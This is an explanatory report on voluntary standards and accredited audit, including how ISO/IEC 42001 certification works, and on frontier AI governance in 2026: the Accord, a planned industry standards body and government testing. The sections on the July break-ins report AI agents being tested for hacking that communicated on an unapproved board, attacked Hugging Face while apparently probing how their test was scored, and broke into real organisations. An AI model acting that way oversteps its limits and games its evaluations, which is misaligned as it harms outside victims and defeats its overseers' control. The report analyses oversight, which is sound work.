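# Voluntary industry standards with accredited third-party audit for frontier AI safety

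## How a voluntary standard, an accredited auditor and a certificate fit together

A voluntary standard with accredited third-party audit is a way to govern an industry without a law that obliges companies to take part. Companies and other experts write a standard for how to do the work, outside auditors check whether a given company follows it, and a separate body accredits the auditors by checking that they are competent and have no stake in the result. Governments often help by hosting meetings, lending technical staff or telling their own purchasing offices to prefer suppliers who follow the standard. Such arrangements are common in information security, food processing and medical testing. In 2026 the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to assemble parts of one. Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord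 on Super Intelligence in September, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Each part is simple on its own, but people often confuse them because the words sound alike. OpenAI, for example, lists its certificates on a web page headed "Our accreditations", but strictly speaking, accreditation is for auditors, laboratories and similar bodies, not the companies they examine.

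### Writing the standard

A standard is a written, shared specification of how to build, test or manage something. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a law review article in favour of governing AI through standards, distinguishes them from the many lists of AI principles published over the past decade. A principle such as fairness gives an engineer very little to act on, whereas a standard has to be specific enough to follow, whether it fixes the shape of a plug, the format of a web page or the way a company keeps its records. Occasionally a product becomes the standard through popularity, as Nvidia's CUDA software did for training AI models, but most standards come from a standards body, an organisation that drafts and revises them under set rules on membership and voting.

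"Voluntary" means only that no law obliges a company to adopt the standard. Buyers, insurers and courts may still press companies to adopt it, and lawmakers sometimes rely on it. For example, CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that the European standards bodies published a standard in July 2026 on quality controls for providers of high-risk AI, and that companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the EU's AI Act once the European Commission formally recognises the standard.

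The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, run a joint committee on AI that follows a typical procedure for writing standards. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. The countries active in the committee first vote on whether to take up a proposal. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to provide experts. These experts write drafts, and the committee comments on the drafts until its members stop raising serious objections.

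The draft then goes to a wider ballot, called the enquiry. National bodies that took no part in the drafting can also vote. Voting is open for twelve weeks, and many countries invite public comments. The draft passes if two-thirds of the active members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. The experts work through the comments and amend the text. If they make technical changes, the draft goes to a final eight-week ballot before ISO publishes it. At least every five years, the members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard.

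The drafts of ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for firms that audit AI management, show how a standard can change before publication. The final draft, which ISO (2025) dates to January 2025, still shows the edits to a 2023 text. The earlier text required auditors to follow a sample certificate, which the final draft made optional. ISO (2025) published the finished standard on 7 July 2025, a little over four months late. It took roughly two years to go from enquiry draft to publication, which is ordinary for ISO, but frontier developers went through several generations of models in that time.

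ISO's procedure is an example of an open consensus process. Consensus means that no important group maintains an objection on a point of substance and that the committee has dealt with the objections it received, but it does not require unanimity. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes core internet protocols, is at the most open extreme. Mueller and Yoo describe it as having no formal membership and letting anyone join the mailing list and argue.

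By contrast, companies found an industry consortium, pay its dues and hold most of its votes. One example is the USB Implementers Forum, which publishes the specification for the USB-C plug. A consortium can often move faster because its members want roughly the same thing. That does little harm when the standard is for a plug, but with a safety standard, the people who bear the risk may have no vote. Mueller and Yoo note that each body's rules on participation, agenda, voting and patents can shape what ends up in the standard, so the term "industry standard" alone is little evidence of who agreed to it.

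### Checking the company, and checking the checker

Suppose the standard exists and a company claims to follow it. The cheapest evidence is the company's own word: it checks itself and announces the result, which is self-declaration. A customer who wants more can send its own people, as a carmaker does when its engineers inspect a supplier of brakes. That customer audit may be searching, but it serves one buyer, and a supplier with forty customers may face forty of them. In a third-party audit, someone who is neither the company nor its customer does the checking once, and everyone can rely on the result. (The audited company normally pays, which raises a problem of its own.)

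If the auditor finds that the company meets the standard, it can issue a formal statement saying so. This is called certification, and a firm that does it is a certification body. Accreditation is a formal judgement by a higher body that the auditor is competent and impartial. An accreditor may observe an audit to assess the auditor rather than the company.

Without that upper level, anyone can sell AI certificates. The British Standards Institution, or BSI (2025), warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers as firms rushed to advertise AI audits. BSI sells accredited audits, so it has an interest in the warning, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that doesn't sell audits, had reached a similar view earlier. After holding workshops on AI standards in autumn 2022, CSET recommended an independent study to guide the choice of accreditation bodies for AI, so that different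 certifiers would judge companies consistently.

Each layer has its own rulebook, and the rulebooks are themselves ISO standards.

| Who has to follow it | Rulebook | The job it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | Assessing certifiers, inspectors and laboratories |
| Certifiers of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditing how an organisation runs its work |
| Certifiers of products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 | Deciding whether the thing itself meets a standard |
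| Inspection bodies | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examining a particular item or installation, such as a lift |

Accreditors also need checking, and in practice they examine one another. A team from other countries' accreditation bodies visits an accreditor and assesses it against ISO/IEC 17011, and other countries accept the accreditor's decisions on the basis of that assessment. Britain has a single national accreditor, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government appointed. The United States has several competing accreditors, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB).

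ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a two-stage audit for a management system. The auditors first read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready, then return to check whether people work the way the documents describe. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to certify the company. The certificate lasts three years, with a lighter surveillance audit at least once a year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it.

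### What a government can do short of a law

Public facilitation is government help that stops short of a legal duty: convening, funding, technical work, endorsement or purchasing rules. It is settled federal policy in the United States. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA) directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that does otherwise must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Act does not require private companies to follow these standards, though the federal government, a very large customer, may prefer suppliers that do.

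OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, sets out how agencies should apply the policy. To count as a voluntary consensus body under the circular, an organisation has to be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by consensus. An agency may still use a consortium's standard where that serves its purpose, but these criteria give companies hoping for federal backing a reason to open their standards work to others.

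The same Act gave the job of coordinating this work across government to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST is not a regulator and cannot order an AI developer to do anything. It holds workshops, circulates drafts, provides measurement scientists, and publishes the results. It produced its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 this way. The framework is voluntary and, as CEPA points out, has no official certificate comparable to the ISO one, so a developer's claim to follow it is a self-declaration unless the developer hires someone to check. NIST could also do more than bring people together, and CSET wanted it to support testbeds, which are shared facilities for finding out whether AI standards work once companies have adopted them.

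### One chain from end to end

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), is open to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, including a laboratory training a frontier model and a clinic that buys a scheduling tool.

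Auditing such a system takes knowledge of AI as well as auditing. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. Under the published text, each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and must have completed ten audit days or three full audits within five years. The team as a whole must know machine learning methods, risk assessment and the law on AI. A certifier may not outsource the audit or sell AI management advice to the companies it certifies. These requirements are reasonable for judging how a company organises itself. They do not include experience of testing whether a model can break into a computer network, because the audit does not involve such tests.

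UKAS, the accreditor, ran a pilot programme in which its assessors watched certifiers at work. At one point it reported witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India, with seven certifiers close to finishing and twelve more to follow. BSI was the first to be accredited, after UKAS assessed its technical capability and management system in detail. BSI is an unusual applicant because it is both Britain's national standards body, with a vote at ISO, and a large commercial certifier. The pilot has since ended, and UKAS's ordinary operations team now handles the assessments, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

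BSI announced its UKAS accreditation on 17 November 2025, though CEPA dates it to January 2026, when the trade association BMTA published its notice, *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). BMTA also described it as the world's first accreditation for this standard. That cannot be right if IBM is correct that ANAB recognised Schellman, an American audit firm, for the same work in 2024. UKAS claimed only that BSI was first under UKAS's own process. BSI (2026) reports that it added ANAB's accreditation in March 2026 to those it already held from UKAS and the Dutch accreditor.

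On 22 April 2026 BSI presented a certificate to Accelleo, a British firm that supplies AI to the defence sector, after auditing its governance, risk management and project delivery. The certificate covers the firm's advisory services, the AI technologies it offers and its computing infrastructure in Britain, according to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026). BSI held three accreditations by then and did not specify in its announcement which of them covers this certificate, so a careful buyer would look for the accreditor's mark on the document. ISO took no part in the audit, because it does not inspect companies or award certificates, although the common phrase "ISO certified" suggests that it does.

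Frontier developers hold the same certificate. Anthropic (2025) announced its own on 13 January 2025 and named Schellman as the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 came out half a year later, so the auditors worked without the finished AI-specific rules. CEPA also lists OpenAI as certified, and OpenAI says its management system covers its consumer and business products and models. Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft have certificates for parts of their AI operations. IBM obtained one in connection with its Granite models in under three months, and its auditors recorded no failures to meet the standard.

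### What the certificate covers and what it leaves open

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it sets how a company must organise its work, not what result it must reach. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". An auditor who issues a certificate therefore claims only that, within a stated scope, the company has a system for managing AI that meets the standard's clauses and was running that system at the time of the audit.

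The company decides much of what that claim covers. It draws the boundary of the system, writes its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and sets its own objectives, which need to be measurable only "if practicable". An annex lists 38 controls, from keeping event logs to giving staff a way to report concerns. The company may leave out any of them if it records a justification in its statement of applicability, which also lists the controls it does use. Its managers then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

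Certification still has some value. A certified developer has to assess how the use and foreseeable misuse of its systems could affect individuals and societies, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. It must audit itself, correct the failings it finds and keep records. After an accident, investigators could use those records to see who had accepted which risk and why. A company that had previously improvised all this would probably become safer by meeting these requirements.

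Two developers might both have AI agents that sometimes escape a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. One has decided that a single escape blocks release. The other has decided that occasional escapes are tolerable, recorded its reasons, and had the right manager sign. The clauses on risk criteria do not prevent both from holding the certificate, as long as each obeys the law and follows its own procedure. Similarly, the control on testing in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text requires the company to document its tests and the criteria for using them, but sets no pass mark.

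The certificate includes no finding about how a model behaves. A reader cannot infer from it that the model refuses dangerous requests, stays within the permissions its users give it, or is still similar to the one in use during the audit. CEPA points out that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free of bias. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

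Companies are less careful in their publicity, and IBM and BSI have both claimed more than an audit of management can support. IBM wrote that its certification validates that its Granite model "aligns with internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI". BSI tells clients they can use certification to show that their AI systems are "developed, deployed, and managed ethically".

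A performance standard sets a measurable result to reach, and good company policies do not make up for missing it. EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, is an example. A laboratory fits the helmet on a dummy head and drops it so that it hits a flat anvil at about 5.4 metres per second. The deceleration of the head must not exceed 250 times the acceleration of gravity.

For a frontier model, the equivalent would be a named test with a threshold, such as a maximum number of times an agent may leave its sandbox in a thousand attempts. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such test, but a product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 could run one. It could also accept an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the management side, so the company would not need a second audit of the same paperwork. The certifier would still need a standards body to agree on the test and its threshold.

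## What frontier AI developers agreed to after the agent incidents of 2026

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. At the time, no organisation was responsible for setting a shared test and threshold for the most capable models. Hassabis wanted the United States to lead an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. It would need a lot of money to hire good people and run large tests, and he expected most of that money to come from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

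Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation through which the US brokerage industry sets and enforces rules for its members. Firms that want to sell securities to the American public generally have to join FINRA, whereas adopting ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, also approves FINRA's rules. An AI body with neither mandatory membership nor federal approval of its rules would have much less power over its members.

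Hassabis's proposal allowed for either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He still calls for international standards.

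### The break-ins

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and code, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. It published a technical report on the incident in August.

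METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. In response, for two weeks OpenAI paused the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

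On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April, Anadolu Agency reported. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites over the summer. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

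Testing models before release does not fully address these cases, because the agents did the damage during tests. Even a thorough laboratory examination of a finished model comes too late if the model has already left its sandbox while the developer was testing it. A standard meant to prevent a repeat would have to cover how developers train and test models, as well as what the models do once customers have them.

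### What the incidents added

The companies' plan for a standards body appears to have come from an essay by Hassabis rather than from the break-ins. He made his proposal two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and six days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the essay started the talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also places the talks before 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

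Before July, the American government had also begun to take more interest in testing. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The press was already reporting that the administration might require clearance for new models.

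Still, CNN's finding doesn't rule out an influence from the July attack. In Rubio-Licht's summary, CNN contrasted the essay with the alarm of early September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and Amodei published his own essay. The talks could have begun at any time in the preceding two months. If they began in August, all the participants knew about the Hugging Face attack. Another Chinese financial news report, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the attack made the existing work more urgent, which fits the dates better than either extreme.

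The incidents also seem to have affected what the companies promised. In the Accord, the six signatories promise to make sure their models do not hack into other systems, and they repeated the promise in December. In October the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents. These points closely match what had just gone wrong, but it is hard to prove that the break-ins put them on the agenda, since researchers had worried about hacking by AI for years.

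### The order that stalled

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the work stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, which is compatible with 李's account. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

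This draft is easy to confuse with two orders that did go ahead. President Trump signed the first, on AI innovation and cybersecurity, in June, before Hassabis had made any proposal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions it. The second came out with the Accord on 29 September. At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

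So the companies went ahead without the government. In mid-September, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the body's tentative name, SAFA, and a plan to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

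### What SAFA would do

OpenAI's confirmation is good evidence that the project exists. The evidence for the details is weaker, because they come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and most other accounts repeat that report. Stan notes that her own outlet had not verified the report. No news of a launch had appeared by 4 December 2026.

According to these accounts, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also turn each company's existing promises into specific practices. That could be useful because an auditor can't check a promise to test a model "thoroughly" until someone specifies which tests to run, how often and with what result. SAFA would also set qualifications for the people and firms that audit models and laboratories.

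Setting those qualifications is close to accreditation, which a separate organisation handles in the ISO system. SAFA would both write the standard and decide who may audit against it, and its founders would be among the companies audited. The working group has also discussed whether SAFA should test models itself. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, bars an accreditor from selling the kind of checks it accredits others to do, because it would be judging its own competitors. SAFA is not obliged to follow that rule, but its founders would need some way to deal with the conflict of interest.

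Much else is undecided:

- **Which models count.** SAFA would write the criteria for a "frontier" model. The planners do not expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, although a model that crossed the threshold later could come under the standards.
- **Who belongs.** The companies have not settled how membership would work. Some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to smaller rivals, and the head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel", a charge that also raises questions of competition law.
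- **What happens to a member that fails.** Stan reports that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion normally ends the firm's business with the public.
- **Who runs it.** The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm a16z who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Other names under discussion include Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

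The working group has also considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, as scientific advisers. According to 李, the group had not formally approached everyone on its list. Both have rare expertise. But METR evaluates frontier models, so Barnes would be advising a body that decides who is qualified to do that work, and Christiano has ties to both a founding company and the government's testing centre. Because the field is small, any body that wants advisers who understand these models will probably face similar conflicts of interest.

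### The organisations already doing some of this

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023 to work together on the safety of frontier models, including common standards. 李 describes SAFA as an attempt at something with more power to act, which could take a direct part in testing. It is unclear from the reports whether the Forum would draft standards for SAFA, merge with it or carry on separately. One person who had worked with the Forum was doubtful about the idea and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public concern.

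CAISI is part of NIST, and neither is a regulator. CAISI has testing agreements with five companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It made the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and renegotiated them before its May announcement. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not among the five, and Microsoft is among them but did not sign the Accord, so developers' obligations differ depending on which documents they signed.

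CAISI is not run by the companies it tests, an advantage that an industry body cannot easily copy. But people in the industry told The Information that it lacks the expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex models. Some members of the SAFA working group would like to add tests to the ones CAISI already runs. They have not decided how to divide the work, so SAFA and CAISI could end up testing the same things. The complaint about CAISI's resources comes partly from companies that want to build an alternative, but a shortage of resources would also be a reason to give CAISI more money.

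### The four layers of the Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September. The company signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang and Elon Musk of xAI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and AP also mentions local opposition to data centres. The hacking incidents were therefore probably only part of the reason for the meeting.

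The document is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", which each company promises to put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
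2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer covers training, which is when the July break-ins happened. The board committee could also matter, because if an auditor finds a serious fault a week before a launch, the committee would hear about it as well as the people in charge of the launch.

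However, the external auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, and each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. A stricter company can even fare worse, because a developer that aims to stop all escapes and misses a few may fail its audit, while one that tolerates some may pass. The Accord contains no common threshold, but the companies did agree to meet and establish shared standards and best practices, so they could still add one.

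The National Law Review lists other gaps. The Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, or on publication of their reports. The government neither chooses nor approves the auditors. No federal agency supervises compliance, and the document contains no penalties. The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It includes a statement that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". According to AP, the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to.

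Zuckerberg signed the Accord even though he has rejected joint safety standards across the industry. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's position is that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. The Accord starts from much the same idea, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company can carry out all four layers without accepting anyone else's definition of safe. This probably explains why the Accord has six signatures when only three companies are known to be planning SAFA.

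### The dates set in December

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with members including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter and began 120 days of work, which should end in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science council on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). When it issued its instruction to report incidents, it warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

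The Accord itself had no deadlines. On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and added some. Reuters quotes the statement that the White House issued afterwards, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes one passage at greater length. Together they give these commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
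- By the same day, the companies announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor their models and keep them from entering other systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

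The companies promised only to aim for the board committee date, so The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) overstates that commitment when it calls these deadlines firm. The December promise on technical controls is also modest, because a company can keep it by publishing a plan, even if the controls themselves are a year away.

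The order of the dates is also a little strange, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could spend that month learning how the company works, and might help it see what the standards should cover. But auditors who advise on the rules and then check compliance with them are partly checking their own advice, which the ISO rules for certifiers are meant to prevent. The word "internal" is also ambiguous. It may mean one shared minimum for what happens inside each company, or a separate minimum that each of the six companies writes for itself. Only a shared minimum would be a standard in the sense of a common specification.

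The meeting also dealt with a more immediate worry about recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on encryption. The task force and the companies repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The table compares the Accord, SAFA and CAISI's testing agreements with the full model of a voluntary standard and accredited audit. Only SAFA has a plan for approving auditors, and none of the three has a stated penalty for a developer that fails.

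| | Full model | The Accord | SAFA, as reported | CAISI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | A standards body with set rules on membership and voting | Each company designs its own controls; all six promise to meet on shared standards | SAFA, which three developers are setting up | No shared standard; CAISI makes an agreement with each company |
| **Who convenes** | The standards body, often with help from a public agency such as NIST | The White House and its task force | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without government oversight | The Department of Commerce, through CAISI |
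| **Who audits** | An independent certifier | An external auditor that the company hires | Outside auditors, and possibly SAFA itself | CAISI tests the models, but does not audit the company |
| **Who accredits the auditors** | A separate accreditor, such as UKAS or ANAB | Nobody | SAFA would set their qualifications | Nobody |
| **What follows a failure** | The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and buyers may go elsewhere | The internal team and board committee see that the company fixes the problem; no outside penalty | Not yet set out | CAISI cannot order the developer to change or withhold a model |

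## The case for standards written by industry

Schemes like SAFA and the Accord are open to criticism because they have no stated penalty for a developer that fails. Supporters of industry standards reply that every way of governing AI has faults, and that the fair question is whether a law would do better in practice. Mueller and Yoo make this argument in detail, though they wrote before either scheme existed and so defend only the general approach.

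Mueller and Yoo start from the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana fallacy", which means rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. An ideal system for AI would answer to voters, draw on deep expertise, react quickly and cost little to enforce, but these aims conflict. Public consultation takes time, for example, and the people who know most about the technology often have a stake in the outcome. Someone will write detailed specifications for AI, whether in a legislature, a court or a committee, and Mueller and Yoo think private standards bodies with open, consensus-based procedures are the least bad choice.

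Supporters of industry-written standards mostly compare private standards bodies with traditional regulation, such as the EU's AI Act and recent American state laws. Even if they are right on every point, they have not shown that private standards are better than a mixed system, such as one in which the government licenses private auditors.

### Letting companies choose between standards

Their first argument is that mistakes do less harm in voluntary standards than in regulation. If a regulator writes a bad technical rule, everyone has to follow it until the regulator changes it, but companies can drop a bad voluntary standard. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, for example, but Wi-Fi had better range and speed, and it won. Companies can also leave a standards body that works badly. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several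 browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

A regulator could set only the required result and leave the method to companies, as regulators do with limits on air pollution. Mueller and Yoo doubt this would work for AI, because its risks are hard to reduce to simple measurements. But a private committee would have the same difficulty, and might end up writing another management-system standard like ISO/IEC 42001.

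They concede that companies may ignore a voluntary standard. Makers adopt Wi-Fi because customers want devices that connect, whereas a standard for reducing discrimination costs money and may not bring in any. Companies might also take their work to whichever standards body asks least of them. Mueller and Yoo offer three replies:

- The government can threaten to regulate if voluntary efforts fall short, and keep the threat credible by reviewing the industry periodically. They cite research on companies' environmental efforts that found support for this effect.
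- Existing law already applies. A lender that uses AI still has to obey lending discrimination law, and a careless developer may be liable for injuries.
- Companies that left an open standards body for a laxer one would risk a public backlash, especially if the academics and civil society groups who stayed behind wrote a stricter standard.

The third reply works best when the public can compare two finished standards and shame companies that avoid the stricter one. Frontier AI does not yet have even one shared standard with test thresholds.

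### Who knows enough to write the rules

The second argument is that industry has most of the expertise. Mueller and Yoo cite salaries of up to $800,000 for people with new AI doctorates, which government agencies can't easily match. Developers see failures first-hand and can find out which safeguards work. Companies that help write a standard may also take it more seriously.

But companies could use this knowledge for their own benefit. A large developer could push for requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet, or for a technical choice whose effects outsiders don't notice. Large companies can also employ full-time standards staff, while a charity may struggle to send anyone to the meetings.

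Mueller and Yoo answer that regulators face the same pressure. They cite a study that found industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups had. They add that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers want different things, which makes it harder for one group to dominate. The remedies they suggest are paying for under-represented groups to take part, managing conflicts of interest and requiring consensus within each group of participants. Without that last rule, a committee could declare consensus over the objections of civil society groups that make up 15% of its participants.

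These are sensible rules, but SAFA's planners have not said whether they will adopt any of them. Its three founders are all model developers, so differences between chip makers, app makers and other companies would do little to restrain them.

The July break-ins also weaken the claim about developers' knowledge. Mueller and Yoo find it hard to imagine developers being caught off guard by their own major advances. Yet OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Developers probably know more about their models than a regulator would, but they may still not know enough.

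### Reach across borders

A national law generally applies only within its own country, whereas companies anywhere can adopt a private standard. This could save a developer from building different versions of a system for different countries, and give poorer countries access to methods that work elsewhere. Mueller and Yoo admit that AI needs less uniformity than the internet, which cannot function without shared protocols. They also accept that governments could in principle harmonise rules more effectively than private bodies could, but doubt that they will do so, because talks on privacy and data flows have stalled repeatedly.

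Governments interfere in private standards bodies as well. A Huawei candidate once ran in a leadership election at 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks. The Wall Street Journal reported that representatives of other Chinese companies were expected to bring back proof that they had voted for the preferred candidate. Mueller and Yoo suggest giving governments a formal advisory role without a vote, so that they have less reason to work through companies.

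Voluntary AI commitments have so far won only partial international support. The "Paris call for AI safety and security" commits its signatories to developing and following common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Six countries and ten AI companies backed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

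### Speed, and tests that change every quarter

Mueller and Yoo cite the EU's AI Act as a warning in their argument about speed. European officials spent more than a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would have a particular use. Lawmakers then had to overhaul it because of ChatGPT, which people use for almost anything. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a vetoed California bill used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Soon after the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with much less computation. Lawmakers can revise such thresholds, but only through formal procedures.

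Moving early has risks for private bodies too. In the 1980s, ISO planned an elaborate set of network standards before anyone had tested them. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force preferred to approve what already worked, and their simpler protocols won. Mueller and Yoo conclude that standards bodies should be wary of writing rules too soon. They acknowledge the objection that waiting for proven methods may expose the public to avoidable harm.

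They also concede that private bodies often recreate the slow procedures of government to seem fair. ISO/IEC 42006, for instance, took about two years to go from enquiry draft to publication.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a body that would revise its tests much faster, "perhaps quarterly to start". It would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", and other models are exempt.
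2. The developer voluntarily shares a frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It can also test whether AI agents deceive people or try to get around their safeguards.
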